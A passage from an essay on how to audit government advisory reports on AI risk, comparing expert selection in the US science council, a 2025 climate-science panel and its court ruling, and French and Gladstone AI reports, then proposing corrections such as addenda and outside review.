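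The council's membership matters more. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes it as bringing together "the Nation's foremost luminaries in science and technology", which is a claim about eminence, not knowledge of any particular subject. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) dates the first appointments to 25 March. Press reports at the time listed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle among the new members. All three lead companies with a lot of money at stake in AI. The president can appoint up to 24 members, so an auditor should use the membership list from the day the report comes out.

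The council's members may not write much of the report. Under President Biden, the council set up a working group on generative AI led by the physicist Laura Greene and the mathematician Terence Tao. The present council could likewise bring in people who test models professionally. Who drafted the report will therefore be a better guide to its technical basis than who sits on the council.

According to the announcement, the task force will engage with frontier model developers, among others. It can hardly avoid consulting developers, but an auditor should look for people who could contradict them, such as government testers, academic evaluators and hospital or power-grid engineers. Stan writes that Michael is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), which may give the task force a new source of evidence.

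Domain experts can cover much of the first two areas. Model control has no older profession to draw on, and AI scientists are the main first-hand sources. If the council has too few of them, the part of the report on model control is the most likely to be weak.

None of the chosen areas obviously covers jobs or fraud against ordinary people. If the report doesn't mention these, that will be because the task force didn't ask about them, so the omission won't be evidence that the risks are small.

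### Five climate scientists and a court ruling

A dispute over climate science shows what can happen when a government picks qualified people who share a view. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five well-known critics of mainstream climate science to review the effects of greenhouse gases: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They included atmospheric scientists, a physicist and an economist, and all had published on climate. The Energy Department released their report in July, and the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

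More than 85 scientists responded with a review of over 400 pages, organised by the climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp. They accused the group of selecting convenient evidence and misrepresenting studies. In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in a separate assessment that the evidence for the 2009 finding had grown stronger.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists also sued. The Energy Department dissolved the group in September, but the case went on. In January 2026 Judge William Young, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, ruled that the department had violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires public meetings and a fair balance of views.

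The ruling was about how the department had formed and run the group. Young did not decide whether the five scientists were right about the climate, so the case is not a legal finding on the science. The scientific criticism came from other scientists, who would have had the same objections if the group had met in public.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Climate science has decades of measurements and a broad consensus, so a panel of outliers is fairly easy to recognise. Researchers are so divided on extreme AI risks that five people could hold similar views and each still be well within the mainstream. But both the climate group and the French Commission would have passed a credentials check, and the problem in both cases was which qualified people were missing.

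### What leaving people out seems to cause

When a report lacks the right AI scientists, critics usually predict several kinds of damage. The five cases here support some of these predictions better than others, but they are too few to establish how often the damage occurs.

The most common worry about a report that leaves out AI scientists is that its view of what AI can do will be outdated, but the evidence for this here is weak. The French Commission's sentence about weapons did become outdated quickly, since OpenAI warned only 13 months later that its models might soon help novices create biological threats. But distinguished AI scientists had approved that sentence. The field changes so fast that anyone can fall behind, and the Commission sensibly recommended reviewing its measures at least once a year. It is still reasonable to expect that people who test new models every month would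 notice a change sooner than officials who read about it, though this is an inference from how the work is done and none of the five cases demonstrates it.

There is better evidence that the reports missed mechanisms. The French report names critical emergent behaviour without explaining it, and the American commissioners proposed building AGI without a plan for controlling it. A specialist would probably have asked how a system could come to pursue a goal that its developers didn't intend. Both gaps are plain in the texts, but there is no way to show that including a specialist would have closed them, because the other members might have outvoted that person.

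The third prediction is that company claims go unchallenged. The French case complicates this prediction, because the AI scientists with the most practical experience worked for companies that would benefit from the conclusion on open models. Adding more people like them would have made the problem worse. The Gladstone report also passed on estimates from company staff, though with a warning. In both cases, it would have helped to add an AI scientist with no stake in the answer, or a domain expert who insisted on seeing the tests.

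Nobody knows the true size of the risks, so it is difficult to say whether any of these reports missed or inflated one. An auditor can show that the French Commission's reassurance about weapons was broader than its source, and that Gladstone AI's percentages had very little support, but neither finding proves that the danger was larger or smaller than the authors thought. The two reports came out in the same month, and both teams had access to leading AI scientists, yet the French report treated extinction as hypothetical and Gladstone AI's treated it as an urgent threat. The choice of experts surely explains part of the difference. The mandates probably explain a good deal too, since France asked for a growth plan and the State Department for an account of security threats.

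The climate group lost credibility among scientists, but the Environmental Protection Agency had already used its report in a proposal. A government that wants a particular answer may not care whether scientists find a report credible. A report with a weak chapter on risk can still make the right recommendation about it, and the French Commission's faults seem to have done little harm to its influence. In January 2025 France created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, which fits the Commission's call for a capacity to test advanced systems.

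Only the climate case led to a successful legal challenge. That challenge relied on the American law about advisory committees, so a government elsewhere may not face the same risk. Judges can at most find the process unlawful, so they can't supply the missing expertise.

### Four replies

An assessor who leaves out all AI scientists loses the facts on which they agree, such as what a model did in a test. Defenders of such a report can answer that AI scientists disagree, so consulting them settles nothing, which is largely true of whether AI will escape human control. But when AI scientists disagree, choosing only some of them decides the answer in advance. A French Commission with Yoshua Bengio in place of Yann LeCun would almost certainly have written a different chapter on extreme risks. It would have been most useful to include both and publish their disagreements.

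Another reply is that AI scientists have interests of their own. This is a good reason to limit what they decide and to disclose their ties, but not to exclude them, because the people who would replace them have interests too. An official at an economic ministry may want AI investment, and a consultant may want the next contract.

A defender of such a report can correctly reply that AI scientists lack domain knowledge too. LeCun and Bengio have no special insight into how a hospital ward copes without electricity or what the Chinese leadership wants, and the American commissioners could reasonably have given AI scientists no vote on the commission's views about China. But this doesn't justify doing without AI scientists on questions about AI itself, such as whether more computing power will produce AGI.

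The last reply, that a report's authors can represent AI scientists by citing their published work, is the most persuasive. Reading 50 good papers may teach an official more than five interviews, and readers can check the citations. That could be enough for an assessment of well-studied risks. But researchers can't correct a report that overstates their findings if they haven't seen it. RAND's researchers would presumably have corrected the French Commission if it had sent them the sentence about chemical weapons. Published work also lags behind current research, and an official may not recognise which of two conflicting papers used the better test. An easy way to catch overstatements would be for the report's authors to email the relevant sentence for each important claim to the lead researcher and ask, "Is this what you found?"

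### Repairing a flawed report

The right remedy depends on how much of the report rests on the error. A government should correct a wrong footnote quickly, but a recommendation to imprison people needs much more work if it relies on anonymous estimates.

An addendum is appropriate when the errors do not change the main conclusions. It should quote the original sentence, give the correction and state whether any recommendation changes. For the French claim about weapons, it could read: "We wrote that AI does not appear to make physical, chemical or biological weapons easier to produce. The study we cited compared plans for biological attacks and did not examine production or other weapons. Our recommendation to build testing capacity is unchanged. We will ask outside specialists to review our conclusion on open models." The authors should put the addendum at the front of the online version,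 since few readers will search for a separate correction.

Outside review is better when the auditor suspects a larger gap but can't tell how much it matters. The government can give three or four people the report's main claims, the sources and about a month. At least one should have tested current models, one should know the field where the harm would occur, and one should be a competent critic of the report. They only need to mark which claims they would change and how, and the authors should publish a reply. For Gladstone AI's report, the reviewers would also have needed confidential access to some of the interviewees.

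If the choice of authors or the mandate shaped the whole report, correcting individual sentences won't help, and a parallel assessment makes more sense. The responses to the climate group show two ways to produce one. The 85 scientists organised themselves and worked quickly and in great detail, but readers could suspect that only people who already disagreed had volunteered. The National Academies had a standing process for choosing a committee, which made their assessment harder to dismiss as a protest. The French counter-report is closer to the scientists' response. It identifies a real error but overstates another charge, as one would expect from critics looking only for faults.

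If a parallel assessment conflicts with the original report, a minister may simply pick the more convenient one. To make that harder, the government can ask both teams to write a joint page listing the claims they agree on, the claims they dispute and the evidence that would settle each dispute. In the French case, the two sides might have agreed that France needed to test advanced models but disagreed about how soon such models could become dangerous.

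Governments should seldom withdraw a report, because later readers need to see what officials relied on. They should instead keep the text available with a prominent notice. If a decision already depends on a claim that failed the audit, whoever made that decision should review it, even if the report has been corrected.

These steps are easiest to take before publication. The president's science advisers could still send their chapter on model control to a few AI scientists with no ties to developers, and name the people who drafted and reviewed each part.
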